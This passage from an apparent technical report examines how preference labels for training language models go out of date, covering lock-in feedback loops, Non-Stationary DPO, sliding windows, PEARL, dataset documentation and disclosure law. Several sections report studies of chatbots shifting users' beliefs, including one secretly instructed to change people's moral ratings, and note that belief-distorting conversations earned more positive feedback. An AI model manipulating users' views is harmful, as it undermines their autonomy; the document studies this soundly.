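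Trends also reverse. In the *ProgressGym* texts, religious content peaks in the 16th century and falls steeply after the 17th. A forecaster who extended the rise before the peak would have predicted even more religion. More fundamentally, a model scores well on Predict by matching later values, whether or not they are better. *ProgressGym* deliberately leaves open which direction counts as progress, so a method could score well by correctly predicting that values would become crueller. A developer who acts on a forecast still has to judge whether the predicted change is an improvement.

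### When a model's influence returns as data

All these positions become harder to apply if the model changes what people want. A deployed model influences its users, some of their opinions enter the next preference dataset, and the next model learns from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could entrench existing beliefs and values, reduce their diversity and eventually make false beliefs permanent.

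In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person regularly makes a noisy measurement and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's opinions. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and people give the AI's estimate a weight λ₂. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those twice. The group fails to reach the truth if

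(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and equal weights, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence in an old opinion changes each time the opinion goes from the people to the AI and back. If the factor is 1.1, confidence grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 trips. New measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so early errors dominate. If the factor is 0.9, old opinions fade and the group finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to the opinion of a larger group, so having millions of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. Fact-checking also makes lock-in less likely.

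Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop by having 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, discuss four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model acted as an authority that summarised the agents' beliefs and reported back to them. On all four topics, the agents converged near one extreme. But language models may not change their positions as people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments. The models changed their positions more often than people but by smaller amounts, and couldn't identify which comments people would find convincing. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues mainly criticise simulations that start from invented opinions, whereas Qiu and colleagues took their starting opinions from Reddit. Even so, the simulation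 is weak evidence about whether, or how quickly, real people would converge.

Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real usage with WildChat, a year of ChatGPT conversations with 167,062 users. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Support was mixed, as diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend also turned downward at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, diversity declined after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

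The researchers say they aren't certain why diversity dropped after updates. A new version might attract different tasks. The data also covers only what people wrote to the chatbot, so it can't show that their opinions changed or that changed opinions reached a later training set.

Later experiments tested the model's influence on people more directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The changes were still present two weeks later, and neutral conversations changed nothing. The chatbot pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale unless they were already at the midpoint. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, but the researchers report that extra checks ruled this out as the explanation. Deliberate persuasion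 is also very different from ordinary use. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, the shift faded quickly and participants' values didn't detectably become more alike. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that one conversation could change people's views on US defence spending, but that it pushed them away from the chatbot's position when the chatbot's framing clashed with their values.

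These experiments support the claim that chatbots can influence people, but not that ordinary use leads to lasting convergence. They tested at most a few short conversations, so they can't rule out a slow effect over years.

User feedback could strengthen this effect. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In feedback data from Claude.ai, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer who trained on these ratings could reward influence that makes later ratings less trustworthy.

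### How far new labels are independent evidence

A simple calculation shows when this matters for preference data. Suppose that 45% of users would prefer an apologetic message if no chatbot had influenced them, and that 20% of users, whatever they would otherwise prefer, come to like the style their chatbot uses. If the chatbot apologises, the share who prefer apologies in the new data is

0.8 × 45% + 20% = 56%

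If the chatbot doesn't apologise, the share of users who appear to prefer apologies is 0.8 × 45% = 36%. Whether or not it apologises, a majority appears to approve of what it already does. With 20% of users influenced, a majority of new labels would favour the chatbot's existing style, whichever it was, if between 37.5% and 62.5% of uninfluenced users preferred apologies. If the chatbot influenced only 5% of users, that range would be about 47% to 53%. Nobody knows what share of users a chatbot influences over years of ordinary use, but a large majority preference would still show in the labels at either level.

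Buying more labels from the same users wouldn't correct for chatbots' influence on their preferences, because it shifts them all in the same direction. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem within a conversation, where people and models repeat one observation until it looks like several. They trained two small models to change their estimates only when a report contained new evidence. With ordinary training, the estimates drifted by about 1 in log-odds after eight repetitions, enough to raise 50% confidence to 73%. The new method cut this drift by about 90%. But the reports were synthetic and the prompt showed where each one came from, whereas a preference label doesn't show how much of the annotator's taste came from using a chatbot.

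New labels are good evidence when they strongly favour one answer, or when the annotators have had little contact with the model or others like it. On close questions, a small majority for what the model already does is weak evidence that people would have wanted it without the model's influence. A majority against it is more informative, because people reached that view despite the model's influence, unless that influence pushed them away from it.

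## Giving older labels less weight in training

Suppose a developer wants a model to follow current preferences on, say, the tone of a message to a manager, but most of the available labels are old. Deleting the old labels would waste the ones that are still right, and keeping them at full weight would pull the model toward earlier preferences. A compromise is to keep every label but give it less weight as it ages.

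### A reward that changes over time

Son and colleagues worked this idea out for DPO and presented the result, Non-Stationary DPO, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They let the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

Statisticians had already used this time-dependent Bradley-Terry model for sports tournaments, because teams get better or worse. Each preference record now needs a fourth entry, the time step t at which the annotator made the choice. A step could be a day, a week or a month. Past steps run from 1 to T − 1, and T is the present.

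Estimating a separate reward function for every step would leave few labels for each. Son and colleagues therefore estimate only the present one and treat old labels as weaker evidence about it. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ( r(w, T) − r(l, T) )

where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest step have a weight of 1, those from the step before have a weight of γ, those from the step before that γ², and so on. As γ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary loss.

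The rest of the derivation follows ordinary DPO. The best policy for the present reward has the same known form as before, so the developer can write the reward in terms of the policy, and the term Z(x) cancels again:

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ( β log( π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ) − β log( π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ) )

In practice, a developer who already uses DPO only has to multiply each pair's loss by one number.

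The discount also offsets DPO's tendency to give more gradient weight to labels left over from before a change than to labels that agree with the rest. If the policy already gives the newer preference a probability of 73%, a label that contradicts it gets 2.7 times the gradient weight of one that agrees. With γ at 0.95, the discount cancels this difference if the contradicting label is about 20 steps older.

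### What a discount of 0.95 does

Son and colleagues used a γ of 0.95 in two of their three sets of language model experiments, so a label's weight halved about every 13.5 steps (log(0.5) / log(0.95)).

Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. With a long history and the same number of labels in every step, the weights add up to 1 / (1 − γ) steps' worth and their squares to 1 / (1 − γ²), so

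effective sample size = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) = 1.95 / 0.05 = 39 steps

A developer with 1,000 steps of data therefore gets an estimate about as precise as 39 steps of equally weighted labels would give. That comparison covers only random error. The labels' weighted average age is still 19 steps, so some bias toward earlier preferences remains.

In the earlier example where support for the apologetic message fell from 80% in February 2024 to 30% in December 2026, pooling equal numbers of labels gave 55%. With monthly steps and a γ of 0.95, the labels from 2024 are 34 steps older and have a weight of 0.17. The weighted share for the apology is then 37%, and the reward model puts the matter-of-fact message ahead by 0.51. (The newer labels alone would put it ahead by 0.85.)

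If the dataset had ten times as many labels from 2024, though, the weighted share would be 62% and the apology would win again. The discount applies to each label, so a large old batch can still outweigh a small new one. The theory behind the method rules this out by assuming that the number of labels in each step stays within fixed limits. Developers who buy labels in six-week contracts don't meet that assumption and may need to adjust for batch size as well as age.

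### How much drift the theory allows

Son and colleagues don't assume that preferences change in any particular way. They assume a limit on the total change, the drift budget B_T:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T

Here θ_t is a list of d numbers describing the best policy at step t, such as how much it favours apologies or practical detail, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists. The best policy can use up the budget in one jump or in many small steps. In one of the paper's simulations, eight numbers move gradually from (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which uses about 3.14 of the budget. A sudden switch between the same two lists would use 2.83.

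The error in the estimate has two parts. Learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy labels, and tracking error comes from using labels that describe earlier preferences. Lowering γ reduces the tracking error but increases the learning error, because fewer labels count. For their proof, Son and colleagues set

γ = 1 − √( B_T / (d · T) )

γ should be lower when there is more drift, and higher when the same total drift is spread over a longer history. For the simulation above, where T is 101, the formula gives a γ of about 0.94.

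The main theorem limits the policy's regret, which is how much less present reward its answers earn than those of the best possible policy. Leaving out logarithms, the limit is of the order

d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of labels. Four times as much drift doubles the limit, and it takes sixteen times as many labels to halve it. With stable preferences, standard methods need only four times as many.

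Because the number of labels per step is capped, getting sixteen times as many labels requires a history about sixteen times as long, with no more total drift. If preferences drift at a steady rate, the total drift B_T grows with the history and the limit stops falling. This is consistent with the effective sample size, which stays at 39 steps however long the developer collects labels.

The theorem is also hard to apply in practice. It assumes that the developer already knows B_T, which is roughly what a developer worried about drift wants to find out. It also covers only policies that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, which are much simpler than a language model.

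### Tests with constructed drift

The simulation with eight parameters used 20 preference pairs for each of 100 time steps, and preferences changed only during the middle third. Ordinary DPO did worst on new pairs from step 101. Non-Stationary DPO kept its reward accuracy above 80% for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97. At γ = 0.5, the effective sample is only three steps, or 60 pairs. That may be enough to estimate eight parameters, but it wouldn't be enough to train a language model.

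For the larger experiments, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on three datasets with artificial dates. The first used survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Labels in the first 33 time steps followed American opinion, labels in the last 33 followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and those in between followed a gradually changing mixture. The researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. On questions the model hadn't seen, Non-Stationary DPO predicted the second country's preferences with above 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Guessing would score 50%, so both figures are low, perhaps partly because the labels were drawn at random from divided opinion.

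In the second dataset, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain step and a different reward model supplied the rest. The discount gave the new labels most of the weight, even when they made up only a fifth of the data:

| Step at which the new labels begin | Share of labels that are new | Share of the weight with γ at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

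When the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed about nearly all pairs, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences, and Non-Stationary DPO was up to 20 points more accurate. Non-Stationary DPO's accuracy stayed above 50% throughout, so the discount at least kept the model from learning the wrong order. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. By the same arithmetic as in the table, with a γ of 0.95, a switch in the last 13 steps would have left most of the weight on the old labels, and Non-Stationary DPO would probably have failed too.

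The third dataset switched from scores for helpfulness to scores for safety. Non-Stationary DPO won again, and its advantage grew as the switch came later. But here Son and colleagues set γ with a formula that included the date of the switch, which a real developer might not know. With a gradual change instead of a switch, Non-Stationary DPO was over 10 points more accurate than ordinary DPO. (The printed formula for the gradual change has its two weights the wrong way round, which may just be a typing error.)

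They also tried adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO. In principle, this lets the model learn which preferences changed and when. On the survey questions, it did no better than leaving the date out. One likely reason is that the model had only about 100 pairs per step, spread over many topics, and was tested on step 101, which it had never seen. More data might help, but the result suggests that developers can't count on a model to make good use of dates in its prompts.

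Without any drift, Non-Stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO, and Son and colleagues conclude that using it does no harm in that case. Giving older labels less weight reduced the effective size of their training set from 10,000 pairs to about 3,900 in this test, with no visible effect on the results. Such a reduction could matter more for a topic with only a few dozen labels.

The researchers created all the drift in these experiments by assigning dates to existing pairs. The shift from American to German views did not come from individuals changing their minds. The results show that discounting older labels works when newer labels follow a different rule, but not how often that happens or what γ would suit a real dataset. *Moral Change or Noise?* collected data that would allow a more realistic test. Its participants answered in several sessions, so a researcher could check whether discounting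 a person's earlier sessions improves predictions of the later ones.

### Sliding windows

A sliding window gives the most recent labels full weight and discards the rest. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents that use websites, defines the window for round k as

{ max(1, k − W), …, k − 1 }

where W is its length. The idea is that conditions change little within the window, while older data would introduce bias.

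With equal data per step, a window of W steps has an effective sample size of W steps, and its labels are on average (W − 1) / 2 steps older than the newest. A 39-step window therefore has the same effective sample size and average label age as a discount with γ = 0.95, but the two methods weight particular ages differently. If preferences switched 20 steps ago, labels collected since then make up 51% of the window but have about 65% of the discounted weight. The discount also leaves about 13% of the weight on labels more than 39 steps old, which the window would exclude.

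Son and colleagues compared the window and the discount only in their small simulation. A window of 33 steps, which exactly covered the period after the change, eventually matched the discount but needed more training. Longer windows included conflicting labels and did worse. The discount was less sensitive to its setting, which matters because a developer seldom knows when a change ended.

### Forgetting only where predictions fail

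Discounts and windows apply to everyone equally, even if only some users have changed their minds. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, describe a more selective method. PEARL chooses between answers that various language models have already written. It leaves those models alone and trains only a small network that predicts how much a particular user will like each answer. The user then rates the chosen answer but not the others, so PEARL sometimes has to try an answer it is unsure about in order to learn. It picks the answer with the highest value of

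predicted rating + c · (recent error for this user) · (uncertainty about this answer)

where c is a constant. The recent error is a running average, 30% of its previous value plus 70% of the latest error. Suppose it stands at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network predicts a rating of 0.8 but the user gives 0.3. The latest error is 0.5, so the average jumps to 0.38, and PEARL becomes nearly four times as willing to experiment with this user. For users it predicts well, it mostly picks the answer with the best predicted rating.

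In most methods of this kind, each rating permanently reduces the uncertainty about similar answers. PEARL restores some of that uncertainty when an error is larger than the user's running average. The increase is proportional to the squared error and affects only answers with similar features for similar users. A cap keeps the uncertainty from rising above its initial level.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 models. To create drift, they turned some users' ratings upside down after the initial training, so that each user's favourite answer became the least liked. These are the average ratings of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, after ten passes through the data:

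| Users whose ratings flipped | PEARL | Always picking the best prediction | No further learning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 55.4 |
| 25% | 65.1 | 63.1 | 60.4 | 54.8 |
| 50% | 64.1 | 60.1 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| 75% | 66.7 | 62.1 | 48.0 | 53.7 |

Most of PEARL's benefit came from continuing to learn. With 75% of users flipped, a network that stopped learning did worse than random choice. With 50% flipped, the version of PEARL that never restored uncertainty scored 61.6, so selective forgetting added 2.5 points. Sliding windows scored between 54.4 and 56.0, barely better than random choice, but they were a severe form of forgetting because even the longest held only 1,000 interactions, fewer than one per user. Uniformly discounting the network's confidence gave 61.4 or 58.1, depending on the rate.

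These comparisons don't show that PEARL would beat Non-Stationary DPO, because the discount in them applied to the network's confidence, not to its training labels. PEARL trains on at most the 2,000 most recent ratings, so it combines selective forgetting with a kind of window.

Ten passes through the same data also make the method look better than it would in real use, since real users don't ask the same questions ten times. After one pass, PEARL's lead with 50% of users flipped was 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. With 25% flipped, always picking the best prediction was 1.3 points better than PEARL, which had a clear lead only with 75% flipped. When the change was more gradual, taking three passes to complete, restoring uncertainty added just 0.2 points by the end.

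The flips are also unrealistic because they reverse all of an affected user's ratings, so someone who had favoured accurate answers would now favour inaccurate ones. The paper's motivating example for selective forgetting is a user who starts to want longer answers but still cares about accuracy. The experiment tests whether PEARL can find the users who changed, but it is weaker evidence that PEARL can find which of a user's tastes changed.

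### Learning from a few recent choices

A developer could also give the reward model some recent choices as examples instead of reweighting the old dataset. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a model trained on the choices of many kinds of people. Given a few choices by someone new, the model infers that person's preferences without further training. A reward model might adapt to December 2026 in the same way, using a handful of choices made that month.

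They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) can't do this reliably from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. It computes an average from the examples and multiplies it by fixed numbers learned in training. But the average choice isn't proportional to the strength of the preference. Suppose the two answers differ by one unit of a single feature, and a choice counts as +1 if the person picks the answer with more of it and −1 otherwise:

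| True strength of the preference | Average choice | Estimate with a fixed multiplier | Average response time | Half of average choice / average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.65 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 2.09 | 0.12 | 4 |

A multiplier that is right for weak preferences underestimates strong ones. When answers differ in several features, this can reverse a judgement. Suppose a person's preference for practical detail has a strength of 4 and their preference for politeness has a strength of 1. An answer with one unit less detail and three units more politeness is worse for them, since −4 + 3 = −1. A model that underestimates the preference for detail as 2.09 would calculate −2.09 + 3 = 0.91 and rank that answer higher.

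The last two columns show their solution. In a standard psychological model, people gather noisy evidence until it favours one option enough, so they decide faster when their preference is stronger. The model implies that

strength = ½ · (average choice) / (average response time)

which a network with fixed multipliers can use directly.

In a simulation, using response times raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for kinds of people unlike those in its training data, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%, for kinds it had been trained on. Sun and colleagues also used real choices by 42 people between pairs of gambles, each of which would give them one of two foods at random. With 16 choices as examples, using response times raised accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5%.

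The proof does not establish the introduction's claim that adaptation from choices alone is impossible even for expressive networks. In the Bradley-Terry formula, preference rates of 73% and 95% imply different score gaps, so repeated choices contain information about preference strength, and a network that isn't limited to fixed multipliers could in principle recover it. The experiments suggest that this is difficult in practice, at least for GPT-2.

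The tests covered differences between people, not between dates. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect. Response times for chatbot answers would be especially hard to interpret, because an annotator may spend much longer reading two long answers than choosing between them. The method also needs someone to select the examples. Using the 16 most recent choices amounts to a very short sliding window, and a careless annotator could have made several of them.

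### One discount for many kinds of preference

All these methods rely on identifying recent judgements, and discounting an existing dataset requires a date for every label, which many datasets lack. Even an accurate labelling date may be the wrong one to use, because the annotator may have judged answers written by a much older model. The date also doesn't show which labels are outdated.

Consider a dataset that spans 100 time steps and covers both grammar and the etiquette of working from home. Suppose each label's weight is multiplied by γ = 0.95 for every step of age. Preferences about grammar haven't changed, so the discount only widens the margin of error for that topic, by about 60%. If opinion on home working changed ten steps ago, the same discount is too weak, because about 60% of the weight stays on outdated labels. A developer could set γ separately for each topic by choosing the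 value that best predicts that topic's newest labels, but narrow topics may have too few new labels for this to work.

A discount also increases the influence of recent mistakes. Suppose 60% of people have preferred answer A throughout, but in the newest five steps a badly worded instruction makes annotators choose it only 10% of the time. With equal weights, the recorded share for A would be 57.5%. With a γ of 0.95, those five steps have 23% of the weight, the share falls to 48.6%, and the model learns the wrong ranking. This is plausible because buyers expect to discard more of a vendor's early batches than its later ones, and a new vendor's first batch is also the newest data in the dataset.

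PEARL's use of surprise doesn't reliably separate changed preferences from careless ratings, because both can be equally surprising. In the PRISM tests, PEARL restored uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, and a version that did so after every interaction scored only 0.4 points lower. A single surprising choice is weak evidence of change when a person often gives inconsistent answers, as some participants in the kidney-allocation study did.

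Giving older labels less weight creates a further problem for safety data, since examples of rare dangers may be old only because few new ones have arrived. With a γ of 0.95, 200 labels from 60 steps ago have as much combined weight as about nine new ones. Because the model uses the same parameters for everything, thousands of newer labels that reward helpful answers could gradually outweigh the old labels that favour refusal. The lower weight wouldn't matter much if no other labels affected the model's behaviour in those cases, since shrinking all the weights equally doesn't change which answer they favour.

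Some researchers instead try to preserve earlier preferences during new training. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes methods that add weights or a memory to do this, and calls continual alignment an "arbitration problem" over which values to preserve, update or apply only in certain contexts. A developer who discounts labels only by age doesn't make that decision. They could exempt labels that express a lasting commitment, such as refusing to help build biological weapons, and discount those about tone. But the exemption shouldn't cover every refusal, because old labels that favoured refusing to classify hate speech would then keep their full weight even though the guidelines have since changed.

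*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "real" drift, in which the right response to the same case changes, from "virtual" drift, in which new cases appear. Giving older labels less weight addresses only real drift, because weighting can't add cases that the old data never contained.

Non-Stationary DPO also assumes that the latest preferences deserve priority, which is a value judgement. It targets preferences at the time of training, so, as Son and colleagues note, later users will interact with a model aligned to past preferences. Even if the developer of the invented chatbot had discounted older labels perfectly in June 2024, the model would still have been following that month's preferences when the office worker asked for a message in December 2026.

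## What dataset documentation should record

A date on every label would let a developer discount the old ones, but a label can also fail to match current use for reasons other than age. In the invented example, the annotator chose the apologetic message in February 2024 from two answers by a model finished in December 2023. The annotator saw them on a particular screen and worked under version 3 of the guidelines. If the developer stored only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, nobody could later work out which of these conditions had changed.

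### Ten fields and where to keep them

Developers can store information about a single judgement (a record), a group of judgements collected together (a batch) or the whole dataset. The last column of this table gives the value of each field for the invented pair.

| Field | Error it exposes | Level | Invented pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt date | Requests that users no longer make | Record | 9 November 2023 |
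| Answering model and version | Policy shift | Record, for each answer | Version finished 18 December 2023, both answers |
| Label date | Preference drift | Record | 14 February 2024 |
| Guideline version | Labels that follow a replaced rule | Record | Version 3 |
| Annotator group | A new workforce mistaken for a change of mind | Record, as a code that links to a separate list | Annotator 0417, second vendor, hired January 2024 |
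| Place and language | Manners from one country applied in another | Record | User in Canada, annotator in the Philippines, English |
| Interface | Choices that depend on layout or order | Batch, with the order of answers per record | Side by side, plain text, A on the left |
| Tools available | Judgements borrowed from a search engine or another model | Batch | Web search, no chatbots |
| Intended use | Labels applied to a new kind of task | Batch | Drafts that a user edits before sending |
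| Review date | Labels that nobody has checked since | Batch | February 2025; no review took place |

Documentation should record each field at the lowest level at which its value varies. Suppose it says only that annotators worked on a dataset from January 2023 to December 2025. A developer who multiplies a label's weight by 0.95 for each month of age should give a label from the last month six times the weight of one from the first, but can't tell which label is which.

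Some questions require both the date of each label and the model that produced each answer. If all the 2024 labels are for answers from 2023 models, and all the 2026 labels are for answers from 2026 models, the dataset can't separate preference drift from policy shift. Recording both fields at least lets readers see this problem before they draw a conclusion from the difference between the years.

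Annotator codes also let researchers check label quality by removing inconsistent annotators, which they can't do if a dataset stores only the majority's choice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators with highly inconsistent answers from two preference datasets. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining annotators weren't necessarily right, since removing people can also change the mix of groups.

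The guideline field needs an entry even when there were hardly any guidelines. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Bai and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that at Anthropic they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. New guidelines don't contradict these labels, because the crowdworkers weren't applying old ones, but the labels can go out of date if people start to use the word "harmless" differently. DeepMind asked annotators whether an answer broke a specific rule, such as one against offering financial advice. For labels like these, the documentation should record which rule the annotator was checking.

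When annotators use tools, their labels can reflect an earlier period than the labeling date suggests. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could consult a search engine and models from five developers, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, under strict guidelines. A choice made in 2025 may therefore partly reflect what a model learned in 2024. The project also discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide. Discarding them is sensible for training but makes opinion look more settled than it was, so the documentation should include the number of discarded pairs in each batch.

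*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents the Community Alignment preference dataset, describes nearly the opposite approach. Its annotators had to follow their own opinions, not an external rubric, and to avoid being influenced by news articles or social media trends. This instruction is worth recording too, although people can't set aside everything they have read in the past year.

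### What existing standards cover

The best-known standard, *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), is a list of questions for dataset creators, grouped under motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. One question is over what period the creators collected the data, and whether the data itself dates from that period. The answer would show the gap between the prompt of November 2023 and the label of February 2024. The paper recommends reading all the questions before collection starts, which matters for dates because a team often can't reconstruct them afterwards.

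A datasheet describes a whole dataset in prose, so even a good one can leave every record undated. Data Cards, a format that Google researchers proposed in 2022, are more structured, with fields for collection dates, labelling methods and descriptions of the annotators, but they also summarise the dataset rather than date each record.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that datasheets already cover some security-relevant information and proposes adding only a few questions. The same approach would suit temporal mismatch. The added questions might cover which guideline versions the annotators used, which models wrote the answers, and when somebody will next check the labels.

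Software can't easily search documentation written as prose. *Croissant* (2024) addresses this with a machine-readable format built on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents. The format has separate layers for general information about a dataset, its files, their structure and the meaning of their data. Its properties are required, recommended or optional, and it can distinguish a fixed snapshot from a dataset that keeps growing. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes an extension of Croissant whose fields include the collection period and annotator demographics.

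If a preference dataset's creators marked one column as the label date in Croissant, a program could find that column and calculate weights without anyone reading the documentation. But Croissant only describes the data, so it can't supply a date that the records lack.

The international standard ISO/IEC 5259-2, published in 2024, deals with the quality of data for machine learning. One of the characteristics it covers is currentness, which in ISO's vocabulary means that data is of the right age for a particular use. A simple way to measure this for preference data would be

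currentness = (labels no older than the limit) / (all labels)

If a dataset has equal numbers of labels from each of the last 36 months, the share within a 12-month age limit is 12/36, or 33%. The limit is hard to choose because labels on different topics go out of date at different speeds, so a single figure for a mixed dataset means little.

People tend to leave out the parts of the documentation that matter most here. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that, in public datasets, the sections on collection and processing, where dates and labelling rules belong, were the least complete, while those on uses and motivation were the most complete. The study covered machine learning datasets in general, so preference datasets might be documented better or worse.

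### What five public datasets record

Five well-known preference datasets differ greatly in what they attach to each record. Bai and colleagues released HH-RLHF in 2022. UltraFeedback (2023) contains judgements by GPT-4, and Chatbot Arena Conversations (2023) contains votes by visitors to the website now called LMArena. PRISM followed in 2024 and Nvidia's HelpSteer3 in 2025.

| Dataset | Label date | Model behind each answer | Who judged | Place or language |
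|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No | No, though subsets reflect stages of training | No | No |
| UltraFeedback | No | Yes | GPT-4 throughout | No |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | Yes | Yes | Anonymous user code | Language |
| PRISM | Yes | Yes | Participant code linked to a survey | Country |
| HelpSteer3 | No | No | Separate judgements without annotator codes | Language |

None of the five datasets has a record field for the guideline version, the tools available or a review date. Later users of HH-RLHF can infer only that its labels are no newer than the paper.

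In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, usually within minutes, so one timestamp covers the prompt, the answers and the label. A developer who buys labels on stored prompts needs a separate timestamp for each of the three.

A model's name isn't always enough to identify it. UltraFeedback and the Arena dataset both contain answers from "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name OpenAI kept while replacing the underlying model. Without a version, nobody can tell whether two answers under that name came from the same model.

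Information about a whole dataset can be of limited use when the individual records lack the same detail. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, reports annotators from more than 80 countries and prompts in 13 natural languages, but the records include only the language, not the annotator's country. A developer therefore can't check whether annotators in Mexico and Spain preferred different answers to Spanish prompts, or whether the proportion of annotators from each country changed during the project.

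### What the law requires

California has the most direct rule about dates. Its Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, the summary must include, among other things, the period in which the data was collected, whether collection is ongoing, when the developer first used each dataset, and what types of labels the datasets contain. The law counts fine-tuning as training, as the National Law Review notes, so it covers preference data.

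The law requires only a "high-level summary", though, and OpenAI's summary gives a single date range for all its data, so the preference labels could come from any year since about 2018. The date of first use could be more informative if developers gave it for each dataset, because a preference dataset first used in April 2024 must contain at least some labels from before then.

The European Union has a similar duty for general-purpose models, the kind that can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment. But the amount of detail depends on the source:

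| Source of the data | What the developer must give |
|---|---|
| All training data together | The latest month in which any of it was collected |
| Web pages the developer collected | The first and last month of collection |
| Large public datasets | The name and a link or, if there is no link, a description with approximate dates if known |
| Conversations with users | Whether the developer used them, and from which services |
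| Judgements by AI models | The names of those models, if they are on the market |
| Labels that the developer paid people to make | A description in prose |

The template's single date for all the data can hide the age of preference labels. If a developer last collected web pages in May 2026 and last bought labels in February 2024, the correct entry is May 2026. The template has no line for the date of human labels, so a developer can comply without mentioning it. Judgements by an AI model might be easier to date than those by a person, because the model's name gives a clue to their age.

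Public preference datasets will rarely reach the threshold for a large dataset, which is 3% of all the public data of the same type used in training. For a developer who used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, whereas 100,000 preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each total only 100 million. Smaller datasets need only a general description, which doesn't have to include dates.

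The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. Enforcement began in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers who train a model further must also update its summary, generally every six months, so successive versions may eventually show when developers added new data.

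Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing mismatch, because it concerns the fit between data and use. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not to ordinary chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, the data must reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. That list doesn't mention time, but a regulator could still argue that "contextual" includes the period of use, or that outdated labels are not "relevant", which the article also requires. The article also covers labelling and updating, and requires developers to state what they assume the data represents.

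The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, including datasheets on where the data came from and how people labelled it. Developers must date and sign their test reports, but the annex doesn't mention dates for labels.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

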